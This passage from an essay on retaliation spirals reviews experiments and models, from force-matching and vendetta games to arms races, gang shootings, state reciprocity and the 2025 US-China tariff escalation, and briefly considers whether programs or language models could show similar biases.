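Whether the force grows steadily or exponentially depends on how the brain weakens the sensation of a person's own push. If it subtracts a fixed amount, people add a fixed number of newtons on each turn. If it divides the sensation by a fixed number, they overshoot by a fixed percentage. Starting from 0.25 newtons, adding 0.4 newtons a turn and adding 38 per cent a turn both give a little over 3 newtons after eight turns, so the two patterns are hard to tell apart. By the sixteenth turn, the fixed addition would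 give 6.65 newtons and the fixed percentage about 43.

*Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) presents the first detailed model of the matching task. Paul Bays and Daniel Wolpert, who had worked on the original experiment, were co-authors. In the model, the brain uses a copy of the command to the pressing hand to predict the touch, then uses that prediction to weaken the incoming sensation. Because the prediction is noisy, people should vary more from one attempt to the next when pressing than when using a slider, even if the average force is the same. New and existing data confirmed this, and the model fitted much better when it weakened the sensation by division than by subtraction.

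That seems to support the explosive pattern, but the overshoot in the table hardly changes between 1 and 2 newtons and then falls. Valè and colleagues describe a second source of error that helps explain this. People have to remember the first touch, and may do so wrongly. Comparing pressing with the slider removes this error, because both methods rely on the same memory. In the figures from McNaughton and colleagues, the gap between the two methods does widen with the force, from 0.61 newtons at the lightest touch to 0.88 at the strongest, though by less than strict division would require. People using the slider also fall further short of the target as the force increases. So attenuation makes replies stronger, but other errors weaken them more and more as the force grows.

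The gain of 1.38 is better read as the average for one exchange of light presses than as a constant of human conflict. Nobody in the experiment had a grievance or a reason to hurt anyone, and the presses were far too light to injure. The experiment does show that force can escalate without malice, even when both sides sincerely try to match each other.

### Judging harm received more harshly

People can also measure an act correctly and still disagree about how bad it was. Psychologists study this with the *dictator game*, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Keysar and colleagues (2008), in *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, ran five experiments with two versions of the game. In one, the dictator starts with the money and gives some away, while in the other, the partner starts with it and the dictator takes some. Giving away $50 out of $100 and taking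 $50 out of $100 leave the partner with the same amount.

When the players swapped roles, those who had received a gift returned a similar amount, but those who had lost money to a taker were more selfish in return, even when the two had ended up with the same amount. Further tests ruled out the difference between gaining and losing money as the cause. Keysar and colleagues conclude that people reciprocate what an act means to them as well as what it costs.

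Krakovsky reports in *How Conflicts Escalate* that participants rated a player who gave their partner $50 as more generous than one who took $30 and left their partner with $70. The takers did not realise how greedy they looked. Each time the players switched roles, the split became less generous. Keysar advises anyone who wants to undo a slight to give back more than they took.

The two sides measure the same harm differently. Suppose Ben takes £10 from Ada and regards it as £10, but Ada feels the loss as £13 and takes £13 in return. She thinks her gain, the ratio of her reply to the provocation, is 1, while Ben sees it as 1.3. If Ben also feels her reply as 30 per cent worse than it was, he will take £16.90. Neither has lied about their intentions or set out to punish the other.

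Not everyone shows this pattern. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, had 232 pairs of students in the United States and Singapore play four rounds of either the giving or the taking game, without telling them how many rounds there would be. In the taking game, the Singaporean pairs took more as the rounds went on, while the American pairs' takings stayed level. In the giving game, the American pairs gave more as the rounds went on, while the Singaporean pairs' giving stayed level. The average amounts given and taken did not differ between the two countries.

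The American result fits poorly with that of Keysar and colleagues, whose participants escalated taking but not giving. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with students in Hong Kong over eight rounds. Taking again stayed level among the Americans. It rose among the Hong Kong students, but the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059, with 34 pairs).

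Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to what people attend to. They argue that East Asian settings encourage people to guard against losses, which makes them anxious and alert to slights, while North American settings encourage people to pursue gains, which makes them happier and more responsive to kindness. Participants reported their emotions only after playing, so the anxiety might have been a result of the taking as well as a cause. A third experiment partly addresses this problem by inducing one outlook or the other in people from a single culture, which produced the same pattern of escalation. Even so, each country's sample in the first comparison came from one university, and differences between two student bodies are weak evidence about whole cultures. It is safer to conclude that some groups do tend to return more harm than they receive, and that the strength of this tendency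 depends on who is playing.

### Anger

Participants in the finger and dictator experiments could believe that they were replying fairly, but people in a vendetta often continue even when they can see that it is ruining them. Bolle, Tan and Zizzo studied this in *Vendettas* (2014) with a game in which two players compete for a single prize. Each starts with some probability of winning. They take turns, and on each turn a player can do nothing or take a block of probability from the other. The taker gains only part of the block and the rest is lost, so each take makes it more likely that nobody will win. The game ends when both players stop taking or nothing is left to take.

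The players reached the worst possible outcome in two-thirds of cases. In an earlier (2010) version of the paper, Bolle and colleagues put the figure at 60 to 80 per cent, whether the players started with equal or unequal chances.

A later version of the game makes it possible to follow the losses ticket by ticket. Sugden and Wang (2020), in *Equality of opportunity and the acceptability of outcome inequality*, divided twelve lottery tickets between two players, nine for the winner of a card game and three for the loser. The loser moved first. Players took tickets in threes, and two of every three were destroyed. Here is one way the game could go if each player takes three tickets whenever possible:

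| Move | Loser's tickets | Winner's tickets | Tickets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Loser takes three | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Winner takes three | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Loser takes three | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Winner has nothing to take | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Loser takes three | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Winner takes three | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Every take gains the taker one ticket, much like a winning raise in the dollar auction. Yet the loser's chance of the prize falls from 25 per cent to zero, and the winner's falls from 75 per cent to about 17 per cent. The loser's last move is the worst because it adds a third ticket. The winner could take only in threes, so the loser's two tickets were safe, but all three could be lost.

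The blocks stay the same size, so this kind of vendetta is closer to endless tit for tat than to a true spiral. Short-sightedness would be enough to explain why the players don't stop only if every take brought an immediate gain. Bolle and colleagues also found large losses when the aggressor gained nothing immediately, and a player who looked only one move ahead would have had no reason to attack in those cases.

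Sugden and Wang point out that playing the game repeatedly reduced the taking only slightly, although experience should have corrected any false hope that the other side would give up, so the players were not simply mistaken about each other. A taste for fairness also explains the taking poorly. Players would have to be willing to sacrifice at least as much as they destroyed, and whoever takes first has not yet suffered any unkindness to repay.

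Sugden and Wang conclude that the game captures mutual resentment and anger combined with short-sightedness. In *Vendettas*, players who reported more anger during the game took more, and those who remembered being angry also tended to remember envy, irritation and jealousy. These correlations don't show whether anger made players take more, since losing a block may make a player both angry and keen to get it back. Bolle and colleagues provide better evidence that anger matters, because they saw less aggression when they allowed cooling-off periods, although a pause also gives people time to think ahead.

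Anger can arise even when the opponent has done nothing to cause it. In the card game in Sugden and Wang's experiment, sometimes both players could replace up to three cards, and sometimes one could replace up to three and the other only one. After the same nine-to-three split, players took more if the game had been unfair than if it had been fair. Even players who had benefited from the unfairness took more, which is hard to explain by a simple wish to restore justice.

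Chlaß (2026), in *Purely Procedural Preferences in Auctions*, disputes this reading because extra replacement cards also improve a player's chance of winning, so the players may have resented the money at stake rather than the rules. This objection is reasonable, since the experiment cannot separate the two motives, though in either case the players were punishing someone who had not written the rules. Chlaß also objects that the vendetta game gives the loser of the card game more options than the winner. But the loser has that advantage under both fair and unfair rules, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

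People can avoid vendettas even when attacking pays. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2014) had players in a game divide their effort between producing wealth and seizing each other's. When the same players met repeatedly, they put considerably less effort into seizure because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after substantial early conflict. To reach peace, players first had to signal their intentions by making themselves vulnerable and passing up the chance to seize a defeated opponent's resources.

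Repetition helped some players in this game but had little effect in the vendetta game. One likely reason is that peace was worth more in this game. A player who stopped fighting could put the effort into production, whereas in the vendetta game a player who stopped taking only avoided further losses. The successful groups also answered fights with restraint, which players can't do if they always match the last move.

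### What could carry over to groups and machines

Sensory attenuation is the least likely of the three causes to operate outside a fist fight. It depends on the brain predicting how its own body's movements will feel, and applying force through a joystick removes most of it. A general who orders an air strike feels nothing of its force, and neither does a program that blocks another program's access to a file. Governments may well undercount the harm they do, but the causes are censorship, distance and poor information, and fingertip experiments cannot measure that error. A program would make a comparable mistake only if its designers had it record its own actions on a different scale from other parties' actions.

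Even without a body, one side can judge the harm it receives harshly, because this requires only that the two sides interpret the same act differently. Groups can easily do so, since their members hear about an attack from their own leaders and newspapers and seldom meet anyone who regards it as a fair reply. This fits Pruitt's observation that people in a spiral see themselves as defenders. A program that compares recorded losses by a fixed formula has no such bias unless the formula contains one. A language model might have it, since it learns from text in which people describe injuries mostly from their own point of view, but the dictator games cannot show whether it does.

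Anger can affect groups through leaders who feel it and publics who demand revenge. But large organisations also have committees, budgets and chains of command, which delay a reply and could work like the cooling-off periods in the vendetta game. The experiments give no reason to attribute anger to a machine, but a machine could also be short-sighted, as the angry players were. A program that always chooses the move with the best immediate payoff would play the ticket game exactly as the table shows, including the loser's last mistake.

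## What changes when more than two parties can retaliate?

Each person in the last section's experiments faced one opponent. With more parties, harm can grow even if no pair would escalate alone, because each party responds to all the others and the responses add up.

### Richardson's model with many nations

Richardson extended his arms race model to any number of nations. Suppose there are *n* identical nations, each with a reaction coefficient *k* towards every other nation, a fatigue coefficient *a* and a grievance *G*. If each holds *x* units of arms, its rivals hold (*n* − 1)*x* between them, so

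d*x*/d*t* = (*n* − 1)*kx* − *ax* + *G*

When (*n* − 1)*k* is less than *a*, each of the *n* nations settles at *G*/(*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*) units. When it is greater than *a*, the arms race grows without limit. The table uses a fatigue coefficient *a* of 1 per year, a reaction coefficient *k* of 0.4 and a grievance *G* of 10.

| Nations | (*n* − 1)*k* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | each settles at about 17 units |
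| 3 | 0.8 | each settles at 50 units |
| 4 | 1.2 | runs away, eventually doubling about every 3.5 years |
| 5 | 1.6 | runs away, eventually doubling about every 1.2 years |

The nations don't have to start with equal arms. The gap between any two of them shrinks at the rate *a* + *k*, because the better-armed one carries the heavier burden and faces the weaker rival. In a runaway race, all of their arsenals end up growing together.

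The fourth nation is no more aggressive than the other three, and any two of the four would settle down if left alone, so someone who studied the six pairs one at a time would miss the runaway. The political scientist Samuel Huntington held that apparent races among three or more states have really been collections of two-state races. Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, doubts this, citing the naval competition between Britain, the United States and Japan that a treaty ended in 1922. Even if Huntington was right, a collection of two-state races can run away when each race would be stable on its own.

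A third party can also undo an agreement between two others. In August 2019, the United States ended the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. American officials pointed to Russian violations, but Zagare thinks the main target was China, which was building up its own missiles while the treaty barred the United States from responding with similar missiles in Asia.

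### What alliances do

Richardson assumed that when nations form an alliance, their reactions to each other "sink to zero". *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (Šiljak, 1976) shows that such an alliance cannot destabilise a stable race. A race is stable if each nation's fatigue outweighs the combined reactions that its arms provoke in the others, when the nations are suitably weighted. For *n* identical nations with fatigue *a* and reaction *k*, this means that *a* exceeds (*n* − 1)*k*. Removing or weakening any reaction can only make the condition easier to meet. An alliance also tends to lower the final level of arms for everyone, including the nations outside it.

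Alliances can also rescue an unstable race. Here are the four nations from the table again, with no change except in who reacts to whom:

| Alliances among the four | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | arms double about every 3.5 years |
| One pair allied, the other two alone | arms double about every 28 years |
| Two pairs | each nation settles at 50 units |
| Three allied against one | each ally settles at about 27 units, the fourth nation at about 42 |

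Šiljak acknowledges the objection that outsiders may react more strongly to nations that have joined forces. The result does not cover that case, and the margin of stability can be small. With two pairs of allies, the race again grows without limit if each nation's reaction to each of its two rivals rises from 0.4 to above 0.5. Europe's two alliances did not prevent the pre-1914 arms race that Richardson studied.

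Zagare's model shows why it is harder for three states to agree to stop than for two. Each state chooses whether to arm. If all three hold back, each gets 1 point, and if all three arm, each gets nothing. Whatever the others do, a state gains a third of a point by arming, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. If one state announces that it will arm, the two that want restraint face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. As a pair, they do best if both hold back, which gives them a third of a point each. But either could get two-thirds by arming while the other holds back, and if both arm, they get nothing.

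If two states manage to stick together, they can persuade the third to join them by giving it some of their points. When only the pair holds back, the state that arms gets 4/3 points and the other two get 1/3 each, for a total of 2. When all three hold back, the total is 3. The pair can then offer the third state 5/3, more than it gets by arming, and still keep 2/3 each, twice what they had.

Zagare sees something like this in the Washington naval conference that opened in 1921. The United States and Britain agreed on limits first, then won Japan over by letting it keep a newer battleship and promising not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific. At Geneva in 1927 the Americans and the British could not agree, and the conference failed. Zagare stresses that the conditions for such a bargain are quite restrictive, since the first pair has to form even though each member would do better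 by leaving.

### How retaliation reaches outsiders

Richardson's nations are all rivals from the start. In a *retaliation cascade*, a quarrel spreads to parties that had no part in it.

In the table above, alliances calm the race because allies stop reacting to each other. But a nation may also arm, or fight, because its ally has. The equations are the same whether it adds arms out of fear or out of loyalty. If each nation in the two pairs responds to its partner's arms with the same coefficient of 0.4, it is again reacting to three others, and the race runs away as if there were no alliances.

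*Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) models states linked by both friendly and hostile ties. The point at which peace gives way to general war depends on the network's first eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the ties as a whole amplify a disturbance. In Richardson's symmetric case, the corresponding number is (*n* − 1)*k*. The eigenvalue depends partly on how sharply the states divide into opposing blocs, so alliances that look stabilising in Šiljak's analysis can become dangerous when they polarise the system.

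Allies can also keep a feud going after one of the original parties is gone. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012) remark in *In the long-run we are all dead* that someone who kills their main opponent may still face revenge from the victim's friends, colleagues or family.

Retaliation also spreads when people blame the wrong party. Suppose a third trader, Cara, sets up beside Ada and Ben. One morning Ada finds £10 of her fruit ruined and does not know which of them did it. If Ben were her only neighbour, she would have known whom to answer. If Cara did it but Ada retaliates against Ben, he has a grievance that he did not have the day before. People may also hold a whole group responsible for what one member did. Hugh-Jones and Leroch (2012), in *Reciprocity towards groups*, note that field studies of conflict describe cycles of revenge between groups, often tied to a belief that one group has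 treated the other unjustly. When people treat any member of the other side as a fair target, each act of revenge can harm someone who took no part in the last one.

Onlookers may join in by punishing someone for the way they punished. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) reviews games in which players pay to fine each other. In two of the studies, players retaliated against about a quarter of all fines. In another, players fined people who had failed to fine low contributors, so even those who stayed out of a dispute could be punished. When a bystander could fine someone who had taken another player's money, many of the takers were willing to retaliate against the bystander, and the threat made bystanders much less willing to step in.

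### Feuds in groups of four

Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, tested how easily such feuds start by having 96 students play a *public goods game* in groups of four. Each player had €20 and could contribute €1 to a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each €1 contributed returned 40 cents to each of the four players. The group gained from every contribution, but the contributor lost 60 cents.

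Five rounds of punishment followed. In each, a player could spend up to €1 to fine any other member, who lost three times as much. Everyone could see who had fined whom. The students played this sequence three times, with new partners each time.

Fehl and colleagues defined a vendetta as at least three fines in a row between two players, where one fines the other, the other retaliates, and the first fines again. They counted 71 vendettas, about one for each group in each sequence. These lasted an average of 3.9 rounds out of a possible five, and almost half ended only because the rounds ran out. Players who took part in a vendetta finished with an average of €10.44, compared with €17.05 for those who never did.

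When a contributor fined a non-contributor in the first round, a vendetta followed in 23 per cent of cases. When a non-contributor fined a contributor, or when both or neither had contributed, a vendetta followed about half the time. People seem to accept a fine more readily when they can see what it is for.

Players' reasons for fining each other also changed as the rounds went on. In the first round, the fines depended on who had contributed. From the second round, players also fined people who had just fined them, and the larger the fine they had received, the larger the one they returned. By the last two rounds, the original offence had largely stopped attracting fines, and players were mostly responding to the last move. A few players, once they had learned how many rounds to expect, saved their revenge for the final round, when nobody could retaliate.

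Fehl and colleagues also ran a two-player version with 42 students and saw only 12 vendettas, or about 11 per 100 pairings. They conclude that groups are more prone to feuds than pairs. A larger group does offer more opportunities for a feud, but the experiment gives less reason to think that each relationship within it is much more volatile. A group of four contains six pairs, and the rate per pair in groups was about 16 per 100. The two-player game also had a single fine costing 50 cents, while players in groups could send one for as little as 10 cents, and the pairs cooperated more, which left them less to punish.

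### Avoiding feuds by not punishing

*Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011) describes a similar, earlier experiment that produced almost no feuds. Punishment could continue for as long as someone chose to punish and could afford to. Fehl and colleagues calculate that only about 7 per cent of the groups went through enough rounds for a vendetta to be possible.

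When a feud could carry over from one period of the game to the next, players recognised the danger and punished far less. They avoided feuds largely by leaving free riders alone. Cooperation and earnings then fell further and further below those in groups where nobody could avenge a fine.

Two differences in the rules probably account for much of the gap between the studies. Nikiforakis and Engelmann let players spend everything they had on a single punishment, so a feud could be ruinous, whereas Fehl and colleagues capped each fine. Nikiforakis and Engelmann's players also stayed with the same people, while Fehl and colleagues' students moved on to new partners. Feuds can therefore be rare either because a group is peaceful or because its members are too afraid of retaliation to enforce its rules.

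Engelmann and Nikiforakis followed this up with a 30-period game in which each player had 20 units per period to keep or contribute. Ten groups played under each of three sets of rules. The table shows the averages for the second half of the game.

| Punishment allowed | Contribution per period | Earnings per period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 22.67 |
| One anonymous round | 14.76 | 27.69 |
| Repeated rounds by known players | 12.53 | 24.34 |

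Anonymous punishment raised both contributions and earnings. Punishment that people could avenge also raised contributions, but the cost of punishing used up most of the benefit, and earnings were not significantly higher than with no punishment. Long feuds in two of the ten groups accounted for most of the heavy spending on punishment. With so few groups, two more or two fewer with feuds could have changed the averages considerably.

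Feuds also become more likely when people disagree about what the rule is. In *Normative conflicts and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening gave group members different benefits from the common pot, so both equal contributions and equal earnings were defensible standards. Punishment in these groups was much more likely to set off retaliation. This fits the high rate of vendettas that Fehl and colleagues saw after ambiguous fines. Andrighetto and colleagues found that contributions and earnings rose when players could tell each other how much they ought to contribute, or had to send a message with any retaliatory fine.

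### Branching ratios

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely measure how hard each side hit, but they can count attacks. The *branching ratio* is the average number of further attacks that one attack directly triggers. It compounds like the gain of a reply, so when the ratio *r* is below 1, the expected number of attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − *r*). That is two attacks when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9.

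If the ratio is below 1, every cascade eventually dies out, because each generation of attacks is on average smaller than the one before, though new quarrels keep starting new cascades. Above 1, a cascade may still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until people or weapons run short. As in Richardson's model, adding parties can raise the ratio above 1. If each attack has a 30 per cent chance of provoking each of three other gangs, the ratio is 0.9, and a fourth such gang raises it to 1.2.

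Researchers estimate the ratio with a *self-exciting model*, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of attacks at time *t* is

*μ* + the sum, over all past attacks, of *rω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the background rate, at which attacks arise without a trigger, and *tᵢ* is the time of an earlier attack. Each attack immediately raises the overall attack rate, and this effect fades at a speed set by *ω*. Over all later time, each attack adds a total of *r* further attacks.

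*Gang Rivalry Dynamics via Coupled Point Process Networks* (Short, Mohler and colleagues, 2014) presents a version for many gangs. When the ratio for a pair of gangs is below 1, random attacks between them do not develop into a lasting rivalry. Unlike in Richardson's model, a gang that has just been attacked concentrates on the attacker and pays less attention to its other enemies, so its reactions do not simply add up. If this effect is strong enough, gangs cannot keep up equal feuds with everyone, and they settle into rivalries of two or three. Police who suppress one feud may therefore free the gangs involved to start another.

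### Estimates from gun violence

*Flexible and Scalable Bayesian Modelling of Spatio-Temporal Hawkes Processes* (2026) applies a self-exciting model to shootings in Chicago, not all of them by gangs. It estimates a branching ratio of 0.32, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.28 to 0.38. About 1,400 of the expected 2,070 shootings arose from the background rate, and earlier shootings triggered the rest. On average, each background shooting led to about half of another shooting. By this estimate, retaliation adds substantially to the violence but is far from sustaining itself.

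Two shootings can occur close together without one causing the other. A hot weekend or a dispute over a drug market can set off several attacks in the same neighbourhood, and a model that omits the shared cause may count the later ones as replies. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much the background rate can vary in the model.

Estimates of the share of shootings triggered by earlier ones vary widely. *Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (2016) puts it at only 13 per cent in Washington, DC, while preliminary slides by the criminologist Charles Loeffler put it at 76 per cent in Chicago between 2016 and 2018. At 13 per cent, each background shooting, meaning one not triggered by an earlier shooting, leads to about 1.15 shootings in total, including itself. At 76 per cent, it leads to more than four. The Washington model lets the background rate change over about two weeks, so that rate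 could include slow acts of revenge as well as the effect of warm weather. In the Chicago slides, the effect of a shooting lasts around 72 days. Loeffler considers this more consistent with extended retaliation, but a violent summer would produce a similar pattern.

Police records of motive provide a partial check. The Washington figure is close to the 14 per cent of homicides that an earlier study classed as retaliatory, and in Chicago the slides compare 76 per cent with 66 per cent for fatal shootings. Both comparisons are encouraging, but a model can get the proportion right while identifying the wrong shootings.

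Brantingham, Yuan and Herz (2020), in *Is Gang Violent Crime More Contagious than Non-Gang Violent Crime?*, analysed more than 3,000 aggravated assaults and homicides in South Los Angeles in 2016. On average, a gang crime triggered twice as many further crimes of its own type as a non-gang crime did, with little or no spread between the two types. Causes that affect both types, such as weather, cannot easily explain the difference. But police classify crimes as gang-related partly by where they happen, and victims report only about 60 per cent of aggravated assaults nationally. If gang members are especially unlikely to report reprisals, the true difference is larger.

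Even when one attack triggers another, the second need not be retaliation. Brantingham and colleagues point out that a gang may follow one successful attack with another, and that a gang under attack may attack a third gang instead of its attacker. According to a University of Alabama summary, a study in *Network Science* found that retaliation was an important cause of further gang attacks, but that old rivalries and a gang's tendency to keep attacking the same target mattered more.

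To separate reprisals from shared causes more convincingly, researchers need to see what happens when someone interrupts the reprisals. In preparation for this, *Investigating Clustering and Violence Interruption in Gang-Related Violent Crime Data* (Park, Schoenberg and colleagues, 2021) used demographic data to model the background rate in Los Angeles as closely as possible. In a conference abstract, Brantingham, Yuan and colleagues report that a city programme that responds to gang incidents halved retaliations, beyond what the police achieved alone. The programme cannot affect shared causes such as a heatwave, so the drop suggests that many of the triggered attacks were replies, although the researchers still relied on a self-exciting model to decide which crimes counted as retaliation.

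## Do states answer the last move or the original dispute?

Researchers who study retaliation between governments use *event data*, which are dated, coded records of who did what to whom. One record might show that India expelled a Pakistani diplomat on a given date. Each type of act has a score for how hostile or cooperative it is. By averaging the scores for each day or week, researchers can track how two states treat each other over time.

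Frank, Obradovich and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale*, used a collection that a computer program compiled from news articles covering 1995 to 2015. Its scores run from −10 for the most hostile acts to 10 for the most cooperative. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, review several decades of earlier work, much of it based on a collection covering 1948 to 1978.

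### How researchers test for reciprocity

A simple test predicts how state A treats state B this week from what each did to the other last week:

*A*ₜ = *c* + *αA*ₜ₋₁ + *βB*ₜ₋₁ + error

Here *A*ₜ is A's average score towards B in week *t*, and *B*ₜ₋₁ is B's score towards A the week before. The coefficient *α* measures inertia, A's tendency to go on as before, and *β* measures reciprocity. If *β* is positive, A returns good and bad treatment in kind. If it is negative, A becomes more hostile when B is friendly and friendlier when B is hostile. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997) call this bullying in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*.

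This is Richardson's arms race equation in weekly steps, with 1 − *α* as the fatigue term and *c* as the grievance term. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.2. If B becomes one point more hostile and stays that way, A becomes 0.2 points more hostile the next week and eventually a total of 0.2/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4 points, more hostile.

The test can show that the last move matters, but it can show little about the influence of the original dispute. Kashmir is worth about as much to India this week as it was last week, so its value is part of the constant *c*, along with everything else that stays the same. *β* can therefore be large even when the dispute itself has a strong influence.

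The scores also measure severity poorly because they depend on the type of act, so an air strike that kills one person can score the same as one that kills a hundred. Event data are therefore better at showing whether states retaliate than whether they retaliate more severely. As with shootings, two governments may also turn hostile in the same week because of a third party or a common shock, rather than in response to each other.

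### Great powers, Bosnia and the Middle East

Goldstein and Freeman's *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991) examined the dispute over whether great powers respond to each other or merely follow bureaucratic routine. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, it found both reciprocity and inertia in the behaviour of all three countries, and found that none of them became more cooperative after hostile treatment.

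The replies were weak, though. In a later study that drew on relations between the United States and China, Goldstein found that states return "less than a tit for a tat". If event scores roughly track harm, the gain is below 1, and quarrels between such states should normally die out. Goldstein also showed mathematically that partial retaliation deters defection nearly as well as full retaliation when states care enough about the future.

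Rajmaira and Ward examined the same three powers and found no short-term reciprocity. They argued that each relationship had a normal level of friendliness or hostility and drifted back to it after a crisis. The disagreement may come partly from the length of the time periods used, since a two-week confrontation that dominates weekly data hardly shows in a yearly average. Rajmaira later found a similar pattern between India and Pakistan, where long memories shaped behaviour more than the latest exchange did.

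Smaller conflicts provide clearer evidence of retaliation. Goldstein and Pevehouse built weekly records of the war in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995. Crescenzi and colleagues report that Serb forces tended to treat the international community as it treated them. Outside powers also became more hostile to Serb forces after Serb attacks on Bosnia, so they were responding partly to harm done to someone else.

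Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, applied the same kind of test to 12 pairs of states and other parties, including Israel and the Palestinians. Nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict reciprocated, as did most of the others. But reciprocity did not predict whether a pair would become more cooperative in the long run. Responding to each other or to the United States seemed necessary for lasting improvement, but not sufficient. Parties that consistently return hostility can stay hostile for a long time, as two tit-for-tat players can after a mistake.

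Frank and colleagues looked for reciprocity worldwide with a different method. If one country's behaviour influences another's, a researcher can use the second country's record to partly reconstruct what the first did. They counted a pair of countries as reciprocating if this reconstruction scored at least 0.25 in both directions, where 1 would be perfect. At least 47 pairs qualified. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses countries that rarely deal with each other.

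States can influence each other without returning like for like, so Frank and colleagues checked what the 47 pairs did after each kind of act. These pairs were more likely than others to answer conflict with conflict, but also more likely to be cooperating again several days later. Nature Middle East (2018) quotes Frank calling them "faster to anger, faster to forgive", and reports that reciprocal relationships based on hostility are relatively rare. The Middle East study found many such relationships because it included so many pairs already in conflict.

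### Triggers and responses in crises

Averages over years of diplomacy may hide what governments do when they fear war. The International Crisis Behavior project, which covers crises since the end of the First World War, records the act that triggered each crisis and how the target responded. Wilkenfeld (1991), in *Trigger-Response Transitions in Foreign Policy Crises, 1929-1985*, found that responses matched triggers to a very high degree, as states tended to answer violence with violence and non-violent acts with non-violent ones. *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process*, which analyses 895 cases from the same project, found that democracies behaved much like other states early in a crisis, because the trigger influenced the response more than the type of government did.

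Studies agree that the stakes of a dispute affect whether a state's reply matches the last move, which would not happen if states cared only about that move. They disagree on the direction of the effect. Wilkenfeld found that when a trigger posed little threat to a government's basic values, leaders sometimes answered a non-violent act with violence. Hensel and Diehl, whose work Crescenzi and colleagues summarise, found that targets of military threats were less likely to reply militarily when the stakes were low. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 and found that low stakes made both sides more likely to reply in kind, whether the previous act was violent or peaceful.

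A low-stakes provocation draws an excessive reply in one study, a smaller one in another and a matching one in the third. Wilkenfeld co-wrote the first and third, which use overlapping data, so the difference between them may come from the years covered or from how the researchers defined stakes. Beardsley and colleagues call stakes low when nobody faces grave damage or a threat to their existence. A government in that position can follow a simple rule, but one that fears for its survival has to consider what will save it, whatever the other side did last.

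Beardsley and colleagues also examine how the challenger answers the target's response, which most studies don't do. For either side, restraint may show that it would keep a promise to stop fighting, but may also make it look weak. Violence may show strength, but it can provoke an opponent whose allies and citizens would punish it for backing down. They advise that a non-violent reply works best from a state whose strength is already obvious, which implies that weaker states find it harder to break a chain of retaliation.

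States may also respond to the way the previous crisis ended. Leng (1983), in *When Will They Ever Learn?*, followed six pairs of states through three successive crises each. Leng expected that, between states of similar military strength, a government that had succeeded would repeat its strategy and one that had failed would bargain more coercively next time. Leng found a significant shift towards coercion after failures. At least one side usually has reason to regard a crisis as a failure, so this kind of learning can make a rivalry more dangerous even if every crisis ends peacefully.

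The six pairs provide only 12 transitions between crises. The study also included only pairs that had three crises, which excludes any pair that learned to settle after the first. *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* (Leng, 1993), a later study, suggests how a state can match its opponent without losing control. Reciprocating strategies tended to succeed when a state showed its resolve before making any concession, combined firmness with flexibility, and stated its intentions openly.

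### The tariff exchange of April 2025

Governments publish the size of each tariff, which makes it unusually easy to see what a reply is measured against. In February and March 2025, the United States put tariffs totalling 20 per cent on Chinese goods, citing the fentanyl trade. China's replies were smaller, with tariffs of 10 to 15 per cent on selected American products, such as coal, natural gas and soybeans.

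On 2 April, President Donald Trump announced a further 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods as part of his "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. The rate came from the trade dispute. The Office of the US Trade Representative had divided the American trade deficit with each country by American imports from it, and the White House halved the result. The 2024 deficit with China was about $295 billion and imports were about $439 billion, which gives 67 per cent, or 34 per cent after halving.

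China's State Council Tariff Commission replied on 4 April with a 34 per cent tariff on all American goods, copying the rate the United States had just announced for Chinese goods. A calculation based on trade balances would not have produced that figure, because China had the surplus.

Trump then threatened to add another 50 percentage points unless China withdrew its tariff by 8 April. China did not, and an order that day raised the American rate from 34 to 84 per cent. The extra 50 points had no basis in the trade formula and were about one and a half times the Chinese increase that prompted them. The ultimatum shows that Trump also meant them to discourage retaliation.

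China raised its tariff on American goods to 84 per cent on 9 April. A few hours later, Trump suspended the higher tariffs on other countries for 90 days but raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 125 per cent, 41 points above China's rate, citing what he called China's lack of respect for world markets. On 11 April, China matched the 125 per cent and announced that it would ignore any further American increases, because American goods could no longer sell in China at that rate.

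| Announced | By | New rate | Increase (points) | Increase it answered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | United States | 34% | 34 | none; based on the trade deficit | – |
| 4 April | China | 34% | 34 | 34 | 1 |
| 8 April | United States | 84% | 50 | 34 | 1.47 |
| 9 April | China | 84% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 9 April | United States | 125% | 41 | 50 | 0.82 |
| 11 April | China | 125% | 41 | 41 | 1 |

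These rates leave out the earlier tariffs, which brought the American total to 145 per cent.

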